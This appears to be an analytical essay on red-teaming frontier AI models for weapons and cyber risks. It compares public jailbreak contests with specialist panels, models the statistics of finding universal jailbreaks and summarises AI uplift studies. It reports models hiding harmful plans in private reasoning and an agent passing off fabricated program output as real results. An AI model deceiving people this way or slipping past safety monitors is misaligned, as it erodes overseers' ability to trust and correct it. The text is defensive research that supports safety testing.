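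Contests have some trouble keeping the people they depend on. The Arena's community has not shrunk, but Fredrikson told Kahn that this took a lot of work and that it "definitely would be shrinking" otherwise. Losing a dozen of the best participants could change what a contest finds, even if losing many who had never broken anything might matter little. Organisers still need the wider crowd, because it supplies new talent and its variety helps in finding failures.

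### Public contests on weapons and cyberattack

Most contest targets involve ordinary rule-breaking, such as leaking a patient's records or overcharging for insulin, but a few public contests have covered frontier risk domains. The clearest case is HackAPrompt 2.0, which the training company Learn Prompting ran in 2025. Learn Prompting's *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI* announced OpenAI as the sponsor and a separate track for CBRNE (CBRN plus explosives). The track opened with a $50,000 prize pool.

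The organisers later raised the prize pool to $65,000 and extended the track to 19 June. Learn Prompting's *4 New CBRNE Challenges + a $65,000 Prize Pool* announced three more challenges for universal jailbreaks and a bonus round with 18 harmful requests. In the bonus round, a solution to a request was worth less when more people solved it, which discouraged contestants from concentrating on the easiest requests.

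About a month after the track's closing date, OpenAI opened its own biology bounty and admitted only people it had selected. The company was evidently willing to pay for a public contest on weapons topics but wanted a closed group for its own product. Both announcements came out before there were results, so they don't show which approach found more.

In May 2025, Gray Swan ran the *Dangerous Reasoning Challenge*, a public contest that offered $20,000 for getting models to plan real-world harm. Its scenarios included chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and sabotage of critical infrastructure. Croft's *Inside the Dangerous Reasoning Challenge* reports that hundreds of people produced thousands of breaks across the scenarios, including biology. In many of these, the model planned something harmful in its private reasoning while its visible answer looked harmless, though such a plan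 may still be useless in a laboratory.

In cybersecurity, a contest can come closer to testing real ability, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. In Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, held from 1 November to 14 December 2025, contestants directed coding agents to hack into computer networks. Hack The Box, a company that trains people in hacking, provided $100,000 in cash and prizes. Gray Swan described it as its first contest in which conventional hacking skill mattered as much as the AI's capabilities. A public biology contest could not offer an equivalent test, because no one would let members of the public try out a model's instructions on real pathogens.

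### Who chooses the targets

In almost all of these contests, the organisers decided what counted as a failure before anyone started, so contestants had great freedom in their methods but hardly any choice of target. Anthropic wrote the questions used to test its classifiers. Gray Swan and its partners wrote the 44 scenarios of the agent challenge and the 41 of the injection contest, including the exact harmful action the attacker had to cause in each.

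Fixed targets are useful because a computer can judge an attempt in seconds, while no team of people could read 5.7 million messages. They also make it possible to compare models. In the injection contest, most scenarios used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge to score its final message from 0 to 10. The organisers based the pass mark on their experience of earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data, so a slightly different rule might have changed some borderline results.

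Contestants in these competitions mostly find new ways to cause harms that the organiser already had in mind. A contest like these would probably have missed GPT-4o's tendency to imitate a user's voice, because nobody would have written a scenario for it. If a biology contest leaves out an important route to harm, thousands of people can attack the model for a month without testing it.

After the record-sized public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON in 2023, the organisers wanted the 2024 event to produce more than one-off jailbreaks. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by a winner of the 2024 event, explains that participants had to look for flaws missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model is supposed to be good for. They chose what to investigate, and the top prize went to the best single submission rather than the most submissions. This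 format gives participants a chance to notice something the developer never considered, but somebody has to read each report and decide whether the flaw is real.

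## When more and more varied testers find more

The simplest argument for opening a test to many people is that several hundred testers may well find a flaw that each has only a tiny chance of finding alone. The argument is stronger when the testers differ from one another, because people who try the same things tend to miss the same flaws.

### The chance that somebody finds the flaw

Suppose that n people test a model, that each has probability p of finding a particular flaw, and that their results are statistically independent. Each person misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

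The public demo of Anthropic's classifiers produced one universal jailbreak among 339 counted participants, which gives a rough value for p of about 0.3%. At that rate, 339 testers have a 64% chance of finding the flaw, while 20 testers have a 6% chance. Doubling the crowd to 678 raises the chance to 87%, and reaching 95% takes about 1,000 testers.

A panel of 20 specialists would match the crowd of 339 only if each had about a 5% chance of success, some 17 times the average contestant's. Someone who breaks models for a living might well have that chance, but a virologist who has never attacked a model could easily be less likely to succeed than the average contestant.

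A rate based on a single success is very uncertain, and this one came from a team of two. Even if 0.3% is exactly right, a crowd of 339 would find no universal jailbreak 36% of the time. Anthropic could therefore have truthfully reported that nobody found one, even with the same filters and an equally good crowd.

### What a failed search is worth

The same formula shows how reassured a developer can be when nobody succeeds. The usual method is to find the highest p that would still leave a 5% chance of nobody succeeding, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, p is close to 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three.

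In Anthropic's earlier, invite-only test, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. With 95% confidence, this puts the success rate per person at no more than about 1.6%, or one person in 60. If the true rate were that high, another 183 similar participants would have a 95% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak.

The result is also compatible with the 0.3% rate from the public demo. At that rate, there would be a 58% chance that all 183 people failed. Luck, rather than any difference between the two tests, could therefore explain why only the demo produced a universal jailbreak.

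The 1.6% bound applies only to the prototype Anthropic tested, and to people like those it invited, putting in similar effort. It also holds only if the 183 testers worked independently. If many of them used the same published jailbreaks, there were fewer separate attempts than people, and the true bound is higher.

A failed search by a small panel gives a much weaker bound. If 20 people find nothing, each could still have had an almost 14% chance of success. The panel's failure may still be reassuring if its members are far more skilled than any likely attacker, but their skill has to be judged separately from the number who failed.

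### Unequal skill, shared methods and uneven effort

The contests have shown that testers are not equally skilled. Suppose only one contestant in a hundred can break the model at all, and each of these has a 30% chance of doing so. The average chance is still 0.3%, and a randomly recruited crowd of 339 still has a 64% chance of breaking it, because the crowd will typically include three or four of these capable contestants. But an organiser who could identify three of them in advance would have a 66% chance with those three alone.

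Differences in skill therefore help a small panel a great deal, but only if the organiser can tell which testers are good. If it can't, a large crowd is useful mainly because it brings in skilled people whom nobody knew to invite, such as the Melbourne lawyer on Gray Swan's Arena.

A crowd is less likely to find a flaw if its members use the same methods. If the 339 contestants fell into groups of ten that always succeeded or failed together because they tried the same things, they would amount to about 34 independent testers, and their chance of finding the flaw would drop from 64% to 10%. Real contestants don't divide into such identical groups, but they read the same forums and copy what worked last time, so the effective number of testers is almost certainly smaller than the number who registered.

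Testers also put in different amounts of time. The demo's participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, or 11 hours each on average. A small, well-paid panel of 20 people could match that total by working 185 hours each, which is less than five weeks of full-time work. The panel would do as well as the whole crowd if only total hours mattered, but not if its members ran out of ideas before the time was up.

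### Why bug bounties need new people

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed rewards from 35 public software bug bounty programmes on HackerOne and found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. In their model, each further bug is less likely than the last by a constant factor. If that factor were 0.8, a researcher who had found one bug could expect to find four more.

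The number of bugs found in a programme, however, rose faster than the number of researchers who joined it. This may be partly because software full of easy bugs attracts more people. But the limit on what each person finds fits an older theory, which Maillart and colleagues set out to test, that each tester has a particular mix of skills and habits of mind and so tries things that others would not.

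Most programmes had a burst of discoveries within weeks of their launch, followed by a long decline. On the average curve, the discovery rate in week 16 is about a third of the rate in week one. Twitter was an exception, with an almost constant rate. Bugs found later earned higher rewards on average, but not enough to make up for the falling odds of finding one, so researchers moved on to newly launched programmes. Maillart and colleagues recommend that organisers plan for this movement and keep bringing in new people to look at each product.

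In software bounties, the company usually fixes a bug once someone reports it, so the remaining bugs are harder to find. In most AI contests, the model stays the same throughout, so the easy weaknesses remain available to every tester. A developer that wants to find different weaknesses should still expect each tester to find fewer new ones over time.

A developer can't tell from any of this how many extra testers are worth paying for. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) notes that the benefits of bounties have proved hard to quantify even for ordinary software, where bounties date back to Netscape's 1995 program.

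### Outsiders who solved what insiders could not

If new people are useful because they think differently, people from outside a field should sometimes do better than people in it. Jeppesen and Lakhani tested this idea in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2009), using 166 research problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone could register and compete for a prize. Up to 80,000 people had registered. Of these, 14,659 opened at least one full problem description, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won. The firms judged 49 problems solved, or about 30%.

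Solvers were more likely to win the further their expertise was from the problem's field. Women also did significantly better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani had predicted this because they reasoned that the scientific establishment has often shut women out, leaving able people on its margins who see its problems differently. The statistical model accounted for people choosing which problems to attempt.

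Their explanation is that outsiders frame problems and search for solutions differently. In one case they cite, a physicist used principles from electromagnetism to solve a problem that had long stumped a firm, which had thought it was a chemical engineering problem. In an older case, the British Parliament offered a prize in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted that the answer had to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem by building a better clock.

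These results are encouraging for open calls, but they come from a sample that favours outsiders. The firms' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of the problems, and the firms had no reason to post the ones their scientists could solve. The study therefore supports bringing in outsiders after specialists get stuck, not replacing specialists with them. Many of the outsiders were also scientists from other fields, who are very different from members of the public with no scientific training.

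InnoCentive also depended on firms being able to recognise a good answer. Jeppesen and Lakhani treat a clear problem with clear criteria for success as essential to this kind of search. A jailbreak contest with set questions and an automatic grader meets that condition, unlike a general request to find out whether a model is dangerous.

The crowd also had to be large, because only about 0.4% of the people who opened a problem description won anything, close to the rate of universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's demo. Jeppesen and Lakhani explain that a new perspective has to be relevant as well as different, and that most new perspectives are not relevant.

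### Does diversity beat ability?

The best-known theoretical argument for variety comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants, all reasonably capable, and wants to hire a team of 20. They describe conditions under which a team of 20 chosen at random does better than a team of the 20 top scorers.

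Most of the support comes from a computer simulation in which Hong and Page put 2,000 possible solutions on a circle and gave each a random value up to 100. Each problem solver was a list of three jump lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tried each jump in turn, moved whenever that led to a higher value, and stopped when none of its jumps did. In a group, the next solver started where the previous one stopped, until no solver could improve the result.

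Hong and Page then compared a group of the ten solvers who scored best individually with a group of ten random solvers. With jumps of up to 12 steps, the best group reached an average value of 92.56 and the random group 94.53. The best solvers tended to use similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places. When each group had 20 solvers, the random group's lead shrank from about two points to about one.

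Hong and Page also proved a theorem that was meant to explain the result. It has four main conditions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver can reach the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, another can make an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

The theorem concerns solvers drawn at random from a pool, with repeats allowed. Under the theorem, there is some group size at which a random group beats an equally large group of the best performers from a larger draw.

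In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. Thompson showed that the theorem is false unless no two solutions have the same value, a condition Hong and Page had left out. With that condition added, Thompson considered the theorem trivial and explained why with dice. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, and by assumption all six together always reach the best solution. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty will almost certainly give fifty copies of the same top solver, who gets stuck alone and does no better with duplicates. The random group wins, but the group it beats is made up of identical copies, which no employer could hire.

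Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes a similar criticism and lists an unlimited supply of copies among the theorem's assumptions. Romaniega also proves a theorem of the same general form, without copies, in which the able group outperforms the diverse one.

The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited 'diversity trumps ability' study* ends with Page's reply. Page argued that the missing condition was a technicality, because ties between solutions have zero probability when values are random. Page said the other conditions are strong because the theorem covers cases in which the random group always wins, and the simulation shows it often winning under looser ones. Page also accepted that ability can beat diversity. On this account, a group does well if its members have many tools and those tools differ, which is a much more modest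 claim than the slogan "diversity trumps ability".

Thompson seems to be right that the theorem proves very little about hiring, but the simulation is harder to dismiss. Grim, Singer and colleagues (*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, 2019) repeated it with groups of nine on 1,000 random circles, and the random group won 97.6% of the time.

Thompson had attributed the random group's success to randomness, which often improves algorithms. As evidence, Thompson showed that groups built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than a typical random group. But that measure compares two lists position by position, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different although they contain the same jumps. When Grim and colleagues chose groups to cover as many different jumps as possible, they did significantly better than random ones, so the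 benefit came from the range of methods.

This means that red-teaming organisers need variety in how testers attack. Testers from thirty countries would look diverse on their application forms, but if they all relied on the same few published jailbreaks, they would try only a narrow range of attacks. A panel of the top twenty testers on a leaderboard could have the same weakness.

Grim and colleagues also found conditions in which groups of the best performers win. On a completely random circle, doing well on one problem doesn't make a solver more likely to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. When neighbouring solutions had similar values, skill carried over between problems, and groups of top performers pulled slightly ahead. Random groups regained the lead when there were many more possible jumps. They also did better than top performers when groups were larger,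 but worse when groups were smaller.

Jailbreaking has features of both cases. Skill seems to carry over, since a small number of contestants did much of the breaking and some attacks worked on many models with hardly any change. This is a reason to choose proven people. But an attacker can send a model almost any text in any language, so the range of possible methods is enormous, which favours a varied group. The simulations cannot show which effect is larger. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models do not give reliable evidence of when.

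A prize contest also lacks the sharing of progress in Hong and Page's groups, where a solver that could never finish alone can still contribute a useful step. Contestants competing for money have a reason to keep a half-working attack to themselves. Two people working together found the demo's universal jailbreak. That is only one case, but organisers could find out more by paying for partial results and letting other testers build on them.

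### Dangers that nobody listed

All of this assumes that the testers are looking for something the organiser would recognise. If a contest has a fixed list of questions, p is effectively zero for any danger not on the list, and the formula gives zero however many people enter. A contestant might notice something else, but would win no prize for investigating it.

GPT-4o imitated users' voices without being asked, a danger that a list could easily miss. Ahmad and colleagues use it as an example of discovering novel risks, but they don't state how many testers took part or how many noticed the problem.

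Testing can be exploratory or structured. For exploratory testing, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them examine the model as they choose. Structured testing may specify the subject, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format for reporting findings. The software also affects what testers look for. An ordinary chat window encourages free exploration, while a data-labelling screen guides testers through specific tasks.

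OpenAI's staff usually choose the initial areas to test, because they see the early results and know what the developers expect of the model. Outside testers can then narrow those areas or add to them. OpenAI may later turn a discovery into an automated test for new models. Open-ended exploration can supply questions for these fixed-target tests, but they can't replace it, because someone has to notice a danger before anyone can write a question about it.

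More testers, and more varied ones, should help here too, because somebody has to use the model in a way that brings out the fault and then recognize that it matters. Many people might bring out the fault without recognizing its importance. A tester who hears a familiar-sounding voice may take it for a glitch, while someone who has worked on telephone fraud would probably report it at once.

AI companies have promised very little of this kind of exploration in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, against 65 criteria. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding unknown risks through open-ended red teaming, where 0% means the policy does not mention the subject and 10% means it barely acknowledges it. Amazon and G42, a technology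 company based in Abu Dhabi, indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve described a process for discovering unidentified kinds of risk, so none firmly committed to having outsiders look for them.

The companies may still explore despite their low scores. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the policies commit a company to do, and they gave no credit for work described elsewhere, such as Anthropic's open-ended red teaming in 2022. They also scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. OpenAI has at times let outside testers explore freely, as Ahmad and colleagues describe. But a company could stop doing so without violating the policies that Stelling and colleagues read.

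## What domain specialists contribute

In biology, chemistry and nuclear matters, domain specialists are usually the first to recognise a danger that belongs on a contest's list of targets. They write realistic threat scenarios and judge whether a model's answers are correct and dangerous. They also help decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, the level of capability at which a developer has said it will add stronger safeguards.

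### Scenarios, answers and thresholds

A threat scenario sets out who might try to cause harm, which steps they would have to complete and where a model could help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the product, explains how the company wrote its biological scenarios with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology. They marked a step as critical if it was essential, several types of attacker would take it, and AI could play a central part in completing it.

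OpenAI's threshold concerned novices. The specialists were also worried that the model could help people who are already experts, and OpenAI added protections against this before launch. The specialists also concluded that an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months, which matters for the design of safeguards because it gives OpenAI time to notice the account and ban it.

OpenAI then drew up categories to distinguish between help with weapons, research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and general science. It used these categories to train the model, build the monitor that checks the model's answers, and select accounts for human review. If the specialists had overlooked a route to harm, all of these safeguards could have missed it too.

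Wrong answers from a good model are hard to spot because they are usually fluent and detailed. OpenAI asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that had its safeguards turned off. On average, they rated its success at the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They also found mistakes that could have set a semi-experienced attacker back by months and cost them thousands of dollars. A layperson reading the same answers would probably have missed the mistakes and thought the model more dangerous than it was.

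SecureBio's staff had a similar experience with the same product. They asked it to use a biological design program. When the product failed to install the program, it wrote a substitute and presented the output as the real program's results. Someone who had never used such a program might well have believed the claim.

Biologists have to judge whether a dangerous answer would work because they can't try it out, while security experts can test an attack directly. In expert-led cyber tests that OpenAI describes, for example, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

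The developer decides whether a model has reached a threshold, but that decision depends on what the specialists report. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High because earlier OpenAI models were already close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. By November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology and chemistry and Critical, a more serious level, for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

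Some new abilities have no threshold yet. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know what result would be concerning.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI its first findings, including the most important one, on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, 18 days after it first received access. The model went on sale on 17 November.

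SecureBio set the model written questions, gave it long tasks to carry out as an agent, and tested which requests it refused. Its virologists also questioned the model by hand. The finding came from one of the agent tasks, which tests whether a model will help someone get round the safety screening of DNA orders. The result depended on which version of the model SecureBio was using:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused on this task |
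|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Outer classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Outer classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full safeguards of the public product (three configurations) | 100% |

With the classifiers off, the model has to refuse by itself. Earlier pre-release models had refused every time, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never did. It was capable of helping, since the version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

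Sometimes the faulty version replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping. The substitution lowers the immediate risk, but SecureBio warned that the same help could still work with a harmful input. A grader who looked only for dangerous material in the output might have judged these cases safe.

Someone testing the public product would have seen 100% refusals both before and after OpenAI fixed the model, because the classifiers blocked every request. The model's weakness would have mattered once somebody bypassed the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off. A contestant who bypassed them might have obtained an answer. But to learn that the model itself had stopped refusing, and to measure how often, they would have needed a version with the classifiers off, which no public contest provides.

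This case is stronger evidence for deep access than for expertise. Writing the task and recognizing that the harmless substitutions were a problem took specialist knowledge. But once the task existed, anyone who could run it on the right version, including OpenAI's own staff, would have got the 2.1%. The perfect score afterwards is also limited evidence, because it comes from the task that exposed the problem and does not show whether the model by itself again refuses other kinds of dangerous request.

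### Sixty-seven specialists and 700 plans

A computer could calculate the refusal rate in SecureBio's task, but estimating whether a model helps a person plan an attack takes far more human judgment. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, attempted this on an unusually large scale in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They tested an unreleased model in all four CBRN domains.

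The 527 planners had no specialist expertise. One group worked with a search engine for a day, then revised its plans on a second day with the model's help. Another had only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. Together they wrote about 700 plans. Facilitators removed remarks that revealed use of a model, so the specialists rating the plans did not know which ones had involved it.

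The study used two types of specialist. Technical specialists mostly had a doctorate in the field or were close to one, though specific weapons expertise or decades of technical work at a nuclear reactor also qualified. Operational specialists knew how terrorists and criminals work and how the authorities catch them, either from research or from long careers in the military, intelligence or the police. The study lists 12 technical specialists each for chemistry and biology, 11 each for radiological and nuclear threats, and 32 operational specialists. These figures add up to 78, but only 67 people took part. The radiological and nuclear groups largely overlapped, and if they were the same 11 people, the total is 67.

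Two technical and two operational specialists rated each plan. Technical specialists scored each step for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, while operational specialists estimated the chance that the planner would complete it and the chance that the authorities would intervene. Both groups estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed. If two scores differed by three points on an 11-point scale or 30 percentage points on a probability, the organisers brought in another rater. At four ratings per plan, the 67 specialists produced at least 2,800 ratings, an average of more than 40 each.

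Gupta and colleagues do not publish a measure of how well individual raters agreed, or how often they needed the extra rater. They do give separate averages for the two types of specialist on plans that involved the model, and in biology these are far apart:

| Domain | Chance of delivery, technical estimate | Chance of delivery, operational estimate | Threshold | Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
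|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 23% | 55% | 69% | No |
| Biological | 7% | 25% | 26% | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 23% | 25% | 7% | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 8% | 14% | 17% | 26% | No |

The two groups of specialists disagreed even more about the chance of mass casualties from the biological plans. Technical specialists put it at 2.6% on average and operational specialists at 19.6%. The rule was to use the lower estimate, so the plans fell below the 4% threshold. Averaging the two estimates would have given about 11%, above the threshold. The plans would still have fallen below the delivery threshold, though by only one point on the operational specialists' estimate.

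Using the lower figure makes sense if a plan needs both sound science and good tradecraft, since an operational specialist may not see why the science would fail. But the threshold was a rough judgment too. The team based it on historical plots, 89 of them biological. None of those 89 had caused 100 casualties, the scale the study was about, so the team used the four that had caused ten or more.

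The study counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score by at least 10% of its scale and the increase was statistically significant, in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological domain met the team's criteria, with the clearest gains in the technical quality of plans written with the model from the start. In response, the developers gave the model further safety training and updated the content filter, and the model was below the thresholds in a repeat test.

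In chemistry, the specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of cases, yet plans made with the model were not materially better than plans made with a search engine. All four domains would have exceeded the organisers' 10% threshold for expert-level instruction on the panel's ratings alone, but the comparison group showed that the model's help made no material difference in three of them. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so even the best estimates of their success are informed guesses.

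### Biologists and government testers on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent make it possible to compare biologists with professional attackers. Three groups looked for ways past the product's biological safeguards before its release in July 2025:

| Testers | Effort | What they could see | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology specialists from the Red Teaming Network | 16 people | The product before release, with early safeguards | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's risk threshold |
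| AISI | Four rounds of attack and repair | Prototypes, the monitors' private reasoning and OpenAI's policy text | Seven universal attacks |
| FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation | 40 hours over two weeks | ChatGPT agent | Three partial weaknesses |

All 16 biologists had a doctorate relevant to biosafety and had taken part in earlier biosafety red teaming for OpenAI. They considered 110 of their 179 submissions unsafe and sent in the other 69 as safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model had refused a harmless request. A subject specialist guided the scoring, and 16 submissions, about 9%, scored above the threshold. OpenAI then either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed, so fewer than 16 may have been real failures.

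AISI's seven universal attacks are probably a more serious result than the biologists' 16 submissions, each of which was one or more conversations that had gone too far on a single set of criteria. OpenAI does not say how many people AISI used or how long they spent, so readers cannot compare the two groups' findings per hour.

AISI's success reflects its access as well as its skill. OpenAI acknowledges that seeing the monitors' reasoning made it easier for AISI to find weaknesses than it would be for a malicious user. OpenAI also built special configurations for AISI to test, and the two teams met about once a week from May 2025 until after the July release. If the 16 biologists had seen the same material, they might have found universal attacks too, though their selection did not guarantee that they were as good at attacking.

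OpenAI also turned the biologists' most difficult prompts into a test of the model without its outer protections. On those prompts, 12.1% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.1% on a selection of risky prompts that resembled ordinary users' requests, which suggests that people who know the subject ask harder questions. The 25 needless refusals that the biologists reported are useful as well, since a contestant who wins prizes for getting dangerous answers has no reason to report refusals of that kind.

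OpenAI fixed all seven of AISI's attacks, but AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary, points out that it was still unclear how hard it would be to find new weaknesses. OpenAI could have addressed this by giving the repaired product to new testers and publishing how long they took to break it. It did plan to share the updated system with AISI for further testing.

OpenAI's other defence was to ban offenders. For two days it sent the red teamers' conversations through its enforcement system, which flagged every active tester, and staff banned their accounts. AI Lab Watch doubts that bans will work against people determined to misuse the model. The trial shows at least that OpenAI could spot heavy testing, though a careful attacker who asks a few questions a week is harder to notice.

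### When the model outscores the specialists

Specialists set the standard for models on written tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, and specialists who took it typically scored 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% with its classifiers off, excluding any questions it refused to answer.

Nineteen scientists with doctorates had a median score of 42% on OpenAI's open-ended test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent and every model OpenAI compared it with scored lower. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on SecureBio's own written tests. The tests are different, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but models clearly improved relative to experts over those nine months.

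Judging a model's answers is now difficult in practice, as Ahmad and colleagues foresaw in 2024. A virologist who would get a question wrong can't easily tell whether the model got it right. An unfamiliar answer might be wrong or better than anything the virologist would have suggested.

Specialists can still be useful judges despite their low baseline, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A judge can look things up, ask colleagues and take a week over one answer. Specialists also wrote the questions and the answer key. And a written test does not cover everything that matters in a laboratory, as the seven specialists who tried ChatGPT agent showed when they estimated how much time an attacker would lose to its errors.

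Panels are also least suited to testing in areas where the danger might be greatest. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version without safeguards would volunteer ideas for new biological threats. Working in a secure setting, they used simple, open-ended prompts like those someone without specialist knowledge might write. According to the passage Turner quotes, they concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats.

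Recognising a new threat would take experts of this standard, but there were only two. By the rule for failed searches, if two people find nothing, each could still have had a 78% chance of success. The evidence is stronger than that, since each expert presumably tried many prompts and could see how weak the answers were. But two people share many assumptions about what a dangerous idea looks like, and a new one might not fit them.

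Specialists' expertise is also narrow. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's tests of virology and human pathogens, but worse on its tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biology. A panel drawn from only one of these fields could have missed either the gains or the losses.

Specialists in the same field disagree about what a model should be allowed to explain. OpenAI concedes that its rules sometimes conflict with expert opinion because experts don't fully agree, especially about research that could be used for good or ill. The company chose to err on the side of refusing.

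### Rubrics, several raters and help from models

One way to reduce disagreement is to write down the grading standard before testing starts. For its questions about the stages of making a biological threat, OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous biological agents, to write a rubric listing what a good answer would contain. An AI model then graded the answers against it. A trusted biosecurity specialist checked the grades, and OpenAI adjusted the rubric and the grader in response. The grader does not need more biological knowledge than the model it is testing, because it only has to compare answers with the list. But the rubric is limited by its writers' knowledge, so the grader may mark down a correct answer that they had not thought of.

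SecureBio similarly drew on specialists' judgment for BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by people with doctoral-level knowledge. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the prompts are divided into the most dangerous topics, topics for verified researchers only, and biology that everyone should be able to ask about. BioTIER can therefore measure excessive caution as well as excessive helpfulness. In SecureBio's earlier *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90%.

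Once the prompts are written, SecureBio can rerun them at any time. When it did, it found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous prompts had risen from 46% to 74%, probably because Google had added or tightened an outer filter. Grok 4.7's rate had fallen from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. A panel that met once before release would have missed both changes.

When raters make independent yes-or-no judgments and the majority decides, using several raters helps only if each is right more than half the time. If each is right 70% of the time, three raters will be right 78% of the time and five will be right 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, three raters will be right 35% of the time.

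OpenAI's 2025 results suggest that specialists still do better as a group than individually. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, while the experts' consensus scored 80%. On the test of faulty protocols, the median expert scored 42% and the consensus 54%. Every model OpenAI tested in July 2025 beat the 80th-percentile expert on practical knowledge, but none beat the consensus. Developers that compare a model with the typical expert should therefore also compare it with a group of experts who have conferred.

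Specialists' time is expensive, so Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI models could rate plans first and specialists could then check the ratings. They warn that organisers would have to compare the results carefully with purely human ratings to avoid systematic bias. A tired specialist with 40 plans to read might accept the model's score without checking it. The rating model may also share a misconception with the model under test, and so mark a wrong answer as correct.

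OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent gives some idea of how well a model could identify dangerous biology content in 2025. On deliberately difficult examples labelled by biology experts, it caught about 84% of the dangerous ones, but about 35% of the examples it flagged were acceptable. That might be accurate enough to decide which conversations a specialist should read first, but not to replace the specialist. Newer models may do better, but developers would need new labels from specialists to find out.

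Experiments can sometimes supply answers that neither a panel nor a model knows in advance. Turner describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, for which seven academics provided 21 unpublished results from their own laboratories. The model reads about each experiment and estimates the probability that it supported a particular hypothesis. Nobody has to judge whether the model's reasoning sounds convincing, because the experiment has already been done. Twenty-one results are very few, and a developer would still need a specialist to judge whether the ability to predict them would help an attacker.

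## Keeping hazardous information contained

A red team that finds out how a model could help an attacker has information that an attacker would want. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can cause harm, and three types matter most for red teaming. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable person can work them out. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something that may already be public. An adversary has to search countless ways to do harm for the best ones, and anyone who singles those out shortens the search.

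Only true information counts as an information hazard, so a model's wrong instructions don't qualify. They may even protect the public. For example, specialists found mistakes in ChatGPT agent's answers that could have delayed an attacker by months.

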